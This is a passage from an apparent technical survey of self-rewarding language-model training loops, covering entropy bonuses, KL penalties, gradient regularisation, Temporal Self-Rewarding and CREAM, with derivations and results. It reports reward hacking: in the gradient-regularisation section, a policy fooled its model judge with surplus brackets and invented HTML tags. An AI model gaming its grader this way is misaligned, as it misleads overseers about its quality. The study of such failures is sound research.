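Mathematical results on a simpler kind of loop help to explain what outside data can do. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a model that generates $K$ candidates, keeps one with a probability that rises with its reward $r$, and trains the next model to imitate the ones it kept. There are no rejected answers and the reward function never changes. If the model trains only on its own selected output, each round improves it by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the rewards:

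$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward available. The average reward can't rise above $r_*$, so the variance has to go to zero. Even with a perfect grader, the loop eliminates the differences in reward that it learns from, and it ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward.

This changes when a share $\alpha$ of each training set comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then still gains in reward over the reference distribution. They also prove that it stays within a fixed distance of that distribution, but only if $\alpha$ is greater than $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. The share must be more than half with two candidates, more than three quarters with four, and more than about 86% with seven.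 The shares that helped in DICE were much smaller, so the distance guarantee wouldn't cover them even if it applied to DPO.

Experiments with image generators fit the theory. The group trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and kept the generated pictures a classifier was most confident about. Using confidence as the reward wasn't meant to favour any class, but the class proportions became unequal when the model trained only on its own selected pictures. When two thirds of the training data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

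In a self-rewarding loop, however, the grader changes too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) come closer to this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, which models users whose tastes drift towards whatever the generator produces. This loosely resembles a judge that comes to favour its own policy's typical answers. Without reference data, whichever kind of output has a large enough early advantage takes over, and the users' tastes settle on it. Adding enough reference data makes the system end in the same state wherever it began.

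With the main experiment's settings, the proof of that second result requires so much reference data that less than one part in ten billion of the training data could be synthetic. In practice, 10% synthetic data was safe. Over 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% without real pictures, but stayed near 10% when real pictures made up 90% of each training set. This kind of theory can explain why outside data stabilises a loop, but developers can't use it to choose how much to include.

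A small share of human pairs may also be too little to correct a grader that is consistently wrong. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes a test on CIFAR-10 in which an attacker manipulated the selection of pictures, and adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. Like the attacker, a judge with a steady bias pushes the model in the same direction in every round.

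The composition of the reference data can matter more than the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four classes of picture at 8% or more of the model's output, with preferences that initially favoured aeroplanes. When half of each training set was real data spread evenly over all ten classes, the four classes each ended up with between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output. When only a third was real, but an algorithm had chosen the mix of classes to protect those four, they each ended up with between 8.4% and 11.3%. The equivalent in a preference loop would be to have people judge the kinds of pairs on which the judge and an outside grader disagree most, instead of a random sample.

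## Entropy bonuses and penalties for drifting from a reference model

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties limit how far the policy moves in response to the grades it already has, which can keep the candidates varied or slow the damage from wrong labels. Unlike human preference pairs, they add no outside information to the loop.

The entropy of a policy measures how widely it spreads its probability over the answers to a prompt:

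$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is zero if the policy always gives the same answer, and $\log N$ if it chooses evenly among $N$ answers. An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the training objective.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

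The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of $h(y)$, the log-ratio in the DPO loss, over the answers that the policy writes. A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the judge's score. The penalty is large when the policy writes answers that the reference model would almost never write, but small when the policy drops some of the reference model's answers. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a policy that drops one of them has a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is about a third of a point on the judge's scale.

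An entropy bonus is a kind of KL penalty, because the policy's divergence from a uniform distribution over $N$ answers is $\log N - H(\pi)$. The bonus therefore pulls the policy towards giving every possible answer equally often, and nearly all of a language model's possible answers are gibberish.

### The best policy under both terms

For one prompt, with $r(y)$ as the judge's score, the objective is

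$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha H(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - (\alpha+\beta)\log \pi(y)\big]$$

Now define the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{\,r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms shows that $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ equals $(\alpha+\beta)(\log \pi^*(y) + \log Z)$. Substituting this into the objective gives

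$$J(\pi) = (\alpha+\beta)\big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. When $\alpha = 0$, this is the policy from which the derivation of DPO starts.

The effect of the bonus is easiest to see in the relative odds of two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\beta \log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\alpha+\beta}$$

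The bonus's weight $\alpha$ appears only in the denominator, so raising it brings the odds closer to even but can't change which answer is more likely. A bonus therefore can't correct a wrong score.

A stronger KL penalty also reduces the influence of the scores, but it keeps the reference model's preferences. Suppose two answers have the same score and the reference model is 9 times as likely to give one as the other. Without an entropy bonus, the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for any $\beta$. A bonus with $\alpha = \beta$ reduces it to 3 to 1.

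### A lenient judge with and without a bonus

Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model and have true qualities of 5, 3 and 4. A lenient judge scores them 5, 5 and 4, overrating the second by two points. The table shows the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$.

| | No bonus ($\alpha = 0$) | Bonus ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer with quality 5 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
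| Probability of the answer with quality 3 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the answer with quality 4 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Mean score from the judge | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Mean true quality | 4 | 4 |
| Prompts on which four candidates all tie | 77% | 51% |

The bonus more than doubles the share of prompts that yield a preference pair, from 23% to 49%, but the model still learns nothing useful on average. In each of these pairs, the quality-4 answer is the rejected one, and the chosen answer is equally likely to have a quality of 5 or 3. Half the labels are therefore wrong, and the average quality gap is zero. The training signal nonetheless appears to have recovered in the loop's records, because the number of pairs has risen.

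A bonus does reduce the harm when the judge scores a bad answer above a good one. If one of two equally likely answers scores a point below the other, the bonus raises the lower-scoring answer's probability from 0.12 to 0.27 with the same settings. This helps if the judge has ranked the answers wrongly, but otherwise it makes the policy worse. A bonus is therefore most useful when the judge can tell good answers from bad but the policy has become too narrow to produce varied answers for it to compare.

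### What happens over several rounds

Many self-rewarding loops use the latest model as the reference model for the next round, which weakens the KL penalty with each round. If the scores don't change, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this equivalence for reinforcement learning. In the three-answer example, the probability of the quality-4 answer falls from 6% after one round to about 0.1% after three.

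An entropy bonus puts a limit on this narrowing. Let $L_k$ be the log-odds of two answers after round $k$ and $\Delta r$ the difference between their scores. With a bonus in every round,

$$L_{k+1} = \frac{\beta L_k + \Delta r}{\alpha+\beta}$$

which settles at $\Delta r/\alpha$. Without a bonus, $L_k$ grows by $\Delta r/\beta$ in each round and has no limit.

The same formula shows why an entropy bonus can be dangerous. Each round multiplies the influence of the earlier policy by $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is one half if $\alpha = \beta$. In the long run, the policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, and nothing remains of the starting model's knowledge of what normal text looks like. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an answer that scores 5 is about 22,000 times as likely as a nonsense string that scores 0. But there are far more than 22,000 nonsense strings for every good answer, so most of the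 probability would end up on nonsense. Actual training stops far short of this limit, but the bonus still pushes the policy toward it.

Adding a bonus to DPO requires only a small change. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward, as in the original derivation, gives a new implicit reward margin:

$$m = (\alpha+\beta)\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

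If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the margin no longer starts at zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and answers whose log-probabilities differ by 10, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if the judge chose the likelier answer and 0.73 if it chose the less likely one, instead of 0.5 in both cases. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the judge chose the less likely answer. This may help if the judge favours typical answers, but it also gives more weight to pairs in which the judge chose an unlikely answer by mistake.

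### When the reward is the model's own probability

Some loops have no judge and take the log-probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives an answer as its reward, $r(y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Training then makes likely answers likelier, which directly reduces entropy. The gradient of the expected reward, with the reward itself held fixed, is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_t] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\log\pi_t(y)$$

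The gradient of the negative entropy is

$$\nabla(-H) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\big(\log\pi(y) + 1\big) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\log\pi(y)$$

The 1 drops out because the probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. At the first step of a round, $\pi = \pi_t$, so the two gradients are identical. An entropy bonus with the same weight as the reward ($\alpha = 1$) therefore cancels the reward exactly.

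The formula for the best policy extends this to a whole round. With $\pi_t$ as the reference model,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{(1+\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The exponent is 1 when $\alpha = 1$, so the policy doesn't change. The next table uses $\beta = 0.5$ and three answers with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Start | One round, no bonus | Two rounds, no bonus | One round, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Any number of rounds, $\alpha = 1$ |
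|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | less than 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first answer wins whether or not it is correct. With this reward, an entropy bonus can only slow, stop or reverse the concentration of probability. It cannot preserve a separate judgement of quality, because the reward does not include one.

### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

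In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for loops with this log-probability reward. They measure the starting model by its condition number $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of $1/\pi_0(y^*)$, where $\pi_0(y^*)$ is the probability the model gives its most likely answer, $y^*$. The condition number is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. They first show that a single round can fail on hard problems. With $n$ training pairs, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its top answer a probability of one half or less can be at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, leaving out a term for the number of possible models.

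The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[(nc)^{-1/2} + \left(\frac{\kappa_0}{n}\right)^{1/2} q^{\,(T-1)/2}\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the best policy for each round and that the KL penalty is weak, with weight at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

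The second term in the brackets shrinks rapidly with more rounds, but it is never larger than the first, because the minimum $c$ by definition includes the starting model and so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. Further rounds can therefore reduce the expression in brackets by no more than half. This limit undermines the conclusion Fu and colleagues draw from the rapid shrinkage, that self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

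The bound is also very loose for long answers. If the model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Even without the factors $\gamma$ and $\delta$, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ falls below 1 only with more than a billion training pairs.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns confidence, not answer quality. A model that puts 99% of its probability on a wrong answer meets the theorem's criterion for success, though other researchers call this outcome collapse onto a single answer.

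The assumptions also do not cover a prompted judge, because the theorem requires the reward to be the log-probability of the answer. A judge's scores can tie, hit a ceiling or favour an answer that the policy rarely writes. Fu and colleagues say their theory fits experiments, including those of Yuan and colleagues, in which performance plateaued after early gains. But Yuan and colleagues' win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by about five points in each of the two self-graded rounds, with no plateau.

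### Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

The evidence for adding an entropy bonus to DPO rounds labelled by a prompted judge is indirect, because none of the following experiments does this. Most of them use reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward, in which the model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. As in a self-rewarding loop, the reward comes from the model and can be wrong.

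Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in this way on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. The model wrote eight solutions per problem at each step. In some runs, each solution also earned a bonus of $-c\log s$, where $s$ is the share of the eight solutions with the same final answer. Averaged over the eight solutions, $-\log s$ is the entropy of their final answers.

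A problem has collapsed when at least 95% of the model's solutions to it give the same answer. Of the problems on which the model was not near-unanimous at the start, 66% to 79% had collapsed after 200 steps without the bonus, compared with at most 2% with the bonus at $c = 0.6$. The next table shows the effect on accuracy.

| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution is correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
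| At least one of 32 is correct | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate reward model picks a correct one of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept many more correct answers among the candidates but removed nearly all the gain in single-answer accuracy. A good outside grader could use the extra variety, as the last row shows. The grader still did best with solutions from the untrained model, so the bonus only reduced a loss that training had caused.

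For a simplified model of a single question, Hwang and Hwang also prove that a bonus treating all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. This extends the earlier log-odds result to the whole course of training. In the same model, sampling at a higher temperature changes how quickly the policy collapses but not whether it does.

A policy can also collapse across questions, giving the same answer to all of them. This happened in many runs when Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, trained a small Transformer to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three, again with a majority-vote reward. Ding then added a bonus for the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch, which encourages the model to use both answers equally often. The bonus stopped the model from giving only one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance.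 The answers were balanced and confident but followed a pattern unrelated to the sums.

An entropy bonus can help preserve the spread of rewards that training depends on. *ReFoCUS* (2025), which describes a policy that selects frames from a video, reports that the standard deviation of the rewards collapsed early in training without an entropy bonus, while a bonus with a weight of 0.001 maintained it. Unlike a self-rewarding language model, this policy doesn't write text, and its reward comes from outside the policy.

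Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test for text in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. Their method combines a majority-vote reward with a reward for novel reasoning, an entropy bonus and a higher limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one of two sets of mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025, a competition it had not trained on. Each cell gives the percentages of problems solved with one attempt and with 16 attempts.

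| | Trained on AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.1 / 42.0 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 6.6 / 27.8 | 14.7 / 34.3 |
| Without the bonus or the higher limit | 9.2 / 32.2 | 12.5 / 37.4 |
| Model before training | 5.5 / 30.0 | 5.5 / 30.0 |

On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, removing the bonus eliminated nearly all the benefit of training. On the larger set, it lowered results slightly with one attempt and more with 16. Removing both the bonus and the higher limit gave better AIME 2024 results than removing the bonus alone, so the value of a bonus depends on the rest of the training recipe.

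### Choosing the strength of a bonus

The right weight for an entropy bonus is hard to find and may change during training. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, describes two runs of a 3B model with the same weight. Entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics and grew uncontrollably when it also contained code. Mistral dropped the bonus and raised the upper limit on probability increases instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion after two failed versions. A small fixed bonus was too weak to prevent collapse, and a large one made the model produce incoherent text. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports pilot runs in which entropy collapsed after about 70 steps despite an entropy term in the loss.

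Where the bonus enters the calculation matters too. The popular reinforcement learning method GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight solutions agree and one differs. The seven each earn a majority reward of 1 plus a bonus of $c\log(8/7)$, and the other earns only a bonus of $c\log 8$. The unusual solution comes out ahead if

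$$c\,(\log 8 - \log\tfrac{8}{7}) = c\log 7 > 1$$

or $c > 0.514$. If the bonus joins the calculation only after the division, GRPO has already magnified the majority reward about threefold, because the standard deviation is 0.33. The threshold then rises to 1.55. A policy that still varies its answers needs somewhat less, about 1.38. Hwang and Hwang's experiments agreed with this. At $c = 0.6$, the bonus prevented collapse when they added it before the division and failed in all five runs when they added it afterwards.

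*Long-MDR* (2026), which describes the training of research agents, avoids a permanently strong entropy bonus. When entropy keeps falling and the outcome reward plateaus, the researchers return to the last checkpoint before the fall and resume with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. They also check for a plateau because entropy should fall when a model becomes justifiably more confident. In a self-rewarding loop, the reward for this check has to come from an outside grader, since the loop's own grades can rise while the answers get no better.

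### A penalty inside the DPO loss

*CREAM*, a study of self-rewarding loops, includes a comparison run with a penalty for drift. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, trained two models of about 7B parameters on pairs that the models labelled with their implicit rewards, because a prompted judge worked poorly at that size. The study's own method, which softens doubtful labels, was a separate run. The penalty run added this term to the DPO loss:

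$$\lambda\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]^2$$

The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common sense and school mathematics.

| | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no penalty | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3, penalty | 80.24 | 81.03 | 81.81 |
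| Llama 2, no penalty | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2, penalty | 49.35 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| Llama 2, outside grader, no penalty | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

On Llama 2, the penalty prevented most of a severe decline, but the model still ended up worse than it started. An outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' correct answers, improved the same starting model's score by 10 points. The main fault was therefore in the labels, which no penalty can correct. On Llama 3, the difference is only 1.1 points, and the penalty run benefited from a weight that could be tuned between 0.1 and 1.

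Wang, He and colleagues label this run "KL", but the term is not a KL divergence, because it is zero whenever the two ratios are equal, even if both answers have become a thousand times less likely. It is also not an entropy bonus, because it involves only the two answers in the pair.

It also penalizes equal margins very differently. If the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 10, the squared difference is about 22,000. If they fall by 5 and 20, it is about 0.00005. Both changes give an implicit reward margin of 1.5 at $\beta = 0.1$. As written, the penalty strongly discourages making good answers more likely and does almost nothing to prevent likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability too. It may have worked on Llama 2 simply because it held back training on bad labels.

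### Gradient regularisation with a model as judge

Ackermann and colleagues tested a true KL penalty with a prompted judge, though not in a DPO loop. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The judge, a fixed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, graded each answer from 1 to 5 and, unlike the judge in a self-rewarding loop, saw the correct answer. For comparison, they also trained with a rule that checked the final answer.

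The group's own remedy, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared length of the policy gradient:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\|^2$$

The effect of a penalty on the size of the gradient can be estimated by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction would make the gradient smaller. The idea is that a policy exploiting a quirk of the judge often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the answers would greatly lower the score. True quality should change more gradually, so scores in flatter regions are more likely to be right.

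| Test accuracy on GSM8K | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B model, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B model, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B model, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. With the reliable rule-based reward, it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, which is consistent with the penalty limiting good changes as well as bad ones. Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison, although the results for the larger model come from single runs.

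The method proposed by Ackermann and colleagues might help less with a lenient judge in a self-rewarding loop. A judge that gives a 5 to a wide range of bad answers makes the reward flat across them, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but wrong maxima. Gradients are also normally small once a loop's answers have grown alike, so a low gradient norm would not show that the judge is accurate.

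There is some evidence that the benefit doesn't carry over to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets of the reference model on a summarisation task. Resets also lead to smaller gradients if training continues long enough after each one. In reinforcement learning, they raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points on three of four models, while in DPO the changes ranged from −1.4 to +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. A prompted judge in an iterative loop could have such peaks, but their DPO runs did not include one.

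### A likelihood term for the chosen answers

DPO rewards a growing difference between two answers and doesn't require the chosen one to become more likely. A likelihood term adds that requirement:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used it to repair a model whose answers had become far too short. Qian trained a 0.6B model with DPO to write more natural Chinese, using labels from GLM-5.3-Flash, a separate model. This judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs. After training on 240 pairs, the median answer had only 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300 and the original model wrote 237.

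Adding a likelihood term with a weight of 0.1 raised the median answer length to 213 characters according to the paper's text, or 156 according to its results table. A weight of 0.3 made the answers longer still, but the improvement in style disappeared. In a blind comparison on 24 pairs, the model trained with a weight of 0.1 scored 77% against the original model, counting ties as half. An earlier model, trained on 89 pairs without the term, had scored 83%, so the term restored length without a measurable gain in the judge's preference. Both scores have wide confidence intervals.

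The likelihood term counteracts displacement by adding $w/|y_w|$ times the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability to each step. The DPO loss gives that gradient a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. For a 200-token answer with $\beta = w = 0.1$, the DPO weight starts at 0.05, while the likelihood term's weight stays at 0.0005. The two are equal when $m$ reaches about 5.3. The likelihood term therefore has most influence on pairs that DPO has already learned, where it stops the chosen answer from losing probability as training continues.

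In a self-rewarding loop, this protection also applies to bad answers that the judge chose by mistake. The likelihood term may also reduce diversity. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy collapse comes mainly from tokens in answers with above-average rewards, which training makes more likely. If the likelihood term is the only term in the loss, training becomes fine-tuning on the top-graded answers alone, which did worse than DPO in Yuan and colleagues' experiments and again on Llama 3.1 8B.

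## Choosing pairs and softening doubtful labels

In the standard loop, each preference pair consists of the current model's best and worst answers, and training treats every label as certain. Developers can change both defaults without any outside data. Pairing answers from different models can restore the gap between chosen and rejected answers, and softening the labels can limit the harm from wrong ones.

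### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

Wang and colleagues, who measured the ninefold narrowing of the quality gap on Llama 3.1 8B, responded with a method called Temporal Self-Rewarding. The rejected answers come mainly from the initial fine-tuned model, whose quality never changes. The chosen answers come from a temporary model that is one training run ahead of the current one. Each round has two phases:

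1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14. The chosen answer is the current model's highest-scoring one. The rejected answer is the initial model's lowest-scoring one if it scored below everything the current model wrote, and otherwise the current model's own lowest. DPO on these pairs turns a copy of the current model into a temporary "future" model.
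2. The future model writes seven answers to each of the same prompts, and the current model grades them. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer from phase 1, it becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer stays the same. DPO on the new pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

In the first round, the current model is the initial model, so phase 1 is an ordinary self-rewarding round with extra candidates for rejection. Using old answers makes a difference only from the second round on.

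Old answers also reduce the number of ties. Suppose the judge gives each of the current model's answers a 5 with probability 0.9 and each of the initial model's answers a 5 with probability 0.5, and otherwise a 4. Seven answers from the current model alone would all tie on about 48% of prompts. Including the seven old answers would reduce the share of prompts that yield no pair to 0.4%.

Phase 2 is more vulnerable to a lenient judge because a future answer replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher. If the judge gives one whole-number grade per answer and each of the current model's seven answers has a 30% chance of getting the top grade of 5, at least one will get a 5 on 92% of prompts. On those prompts, no future answer can score higher, even if it is better.

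### Results of Temporal Self-Rewarding

The table compares the last round of an ordinary self-rewarding loop with the last round of Temporal Self-Rewarding. GPT-4o judged both benchmarks.

| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.42 → 8.20 | 3.37 → 3.41 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.69 → 29.44 | 19.92 → 27.94 | 8.8 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.91 → 33.66 | 35.57 → 38.70 | 38.9 → 40.1 |
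| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.14 → 35.90 | 21.53 → 34.01 | 21.5 → 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.58 → 35.16 | 25.48 → 30.58 | 12.8 → 15.7 |

The gains are large on the three 7B and 8B models and much smaller on the 70B model, where the ordinary loop was still producing good gains. On the 3B model, the raw win rate more than doubled but the length-corrected rate hardly changed, so most of that gain probably came from longer answers.

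Temporal Self-Rewarding ran for two rounds and the ordinary loop for four. Each temporal round trains two models, so both methods used four DPO runs. In each round, the temporal method generates and grades 21 answers per prompt, compared with seven in the ordinary loop, for totals of 42 over two rounds and 28 over four. However, the ordinary loop trained on twice as many different prompts.

Wang and colleagues also ran the method without phase 2, so it differed from the ordinary loop only in how it chose rejected answers. The next table gives raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B by number of completed DPO runs.

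| DPO runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
| Old rejected answers only | 11.61% | 19.69% | 27.20% | 29.06% |
| Full method | – | 19.07% | – | 29.44% |

For the same number of DPO runs, nearly all of the gain comes from the old rejected answers. The future model adds 0.4 points to the final raw win rate, 2.2 points to the length-corrected rate and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. A developer could therefore skip phase 2 and lose little, although the simpler version requires four rounds and a total of 56 generated answers per prompt.

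### Whether old answers make useful negatives

Old answers from a weaker model are easy to beat, so using them might widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers in the training data without helping the model choose between the answers it writes now.

A simple calculation shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the current model writes a good answer G and a slightly worse answer B equally often, and almost never writes O, an old answer that is worse than both. Suppose also that each answer has its own adjustable score (its logit) and that the probabilities depend only on these scores. The first DPO step on a pair then raises the chosen answer's score by one unit and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. As in the earlier narrow-gap example, the judge prefers G to B 56% of the time.

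| Pair | Label accuracy | Expected change in the log-odds of G over B |
|---|---|---|
| G and B | 56% | 0.56 × 2 − 0.44 × 2 = 0.24 |
| The judge's favourite of G and B, against O | 100% | 0.56 × 1 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.12 |

Using the old answer, O, as the rejected answer makes every label correct but halves what the model learns about the answers it currently writes. The model had already stopped writing O, so lowering O's probability achieves nothing, and training on the pair works like fine-tuning on the chosen answer alone.

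In a real network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so the calculation is too pessimistic. Training against an old answer can also discourage faults it shares with newer ones. The results on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this happens. With old rejected answers, the model's lead over the ordinary loop was only 0.6 points after one DPO run, when the "old" answers still came from the current model. It grew to 4 points after two runs and 10 after three. The full method also raised scores on tests with known answers slightly more than the ordinary loop did. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary loop, and on TruthfulQA from 50.5% to 54.4%, compared with 51.8%.

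Wang and colleagues explain this differently. They say the wider gap keeps the implicit reward margin large, which keeps the gradient strong. But a larger margin lowers a pair's weight, so a stronger gradient would have to come from greater differences between the pair's answers.

Learning from old answers may teach the model to write too much. If newer answers are longer than old ones, the model can reduce its loss simply by writing more. Llama 3.1 8B's answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,324 characters before training to 2,063 after it. A run with Auto-J 13B as the judge points to this problem. In the second temporal round, the raw win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%, almost the same as the ordinary loop's 19.6% with the same judge. The temporal method still had a clear advantage on Arena-Hard, at 22.4% against 13.8%.

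The objection is therefore wrong if it means that the model learns nothing from old rejected answers. But the judge may be unable to rank current answers even when the training data has a wide gap. One test would be to keep the old rejected answers and pick the chosen answer at random from the current model's seven. If the model improved just as much, the judge's ranking of current answers would be contributing nothing.

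The method also depends on the current model being better than the initial one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would stop working if ordinary self-rewarding brought no improvement. It could do harm in a loop that is getting worse. If the latest answers are more convincing but no more correct, as in the hidden-answer audit on school mathematics, the judge will rate them above the old ones, and training will reinforce the fault.

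### How CREAM softens labels

Wang, He and colleagues developed CREAM, which keeps the usual choice of pairs but changes how strongly the model trains on their labels. They reason that if two versions of a model rank the same answers differently, the answers are probably close in quality and the labels doubtful.

The main experiments ranked answers by implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference, instead of using a prompted judge. In each round, the current model writes five answers to each prompt. The current and previous versions both rank them, and Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree:

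$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means reversed ones. The consistency rate $C = (\tau+1)/2$ converts τ to a scale from 0 to 1. Without ties, $C$ is the share of pairs that both versions rank the same way.

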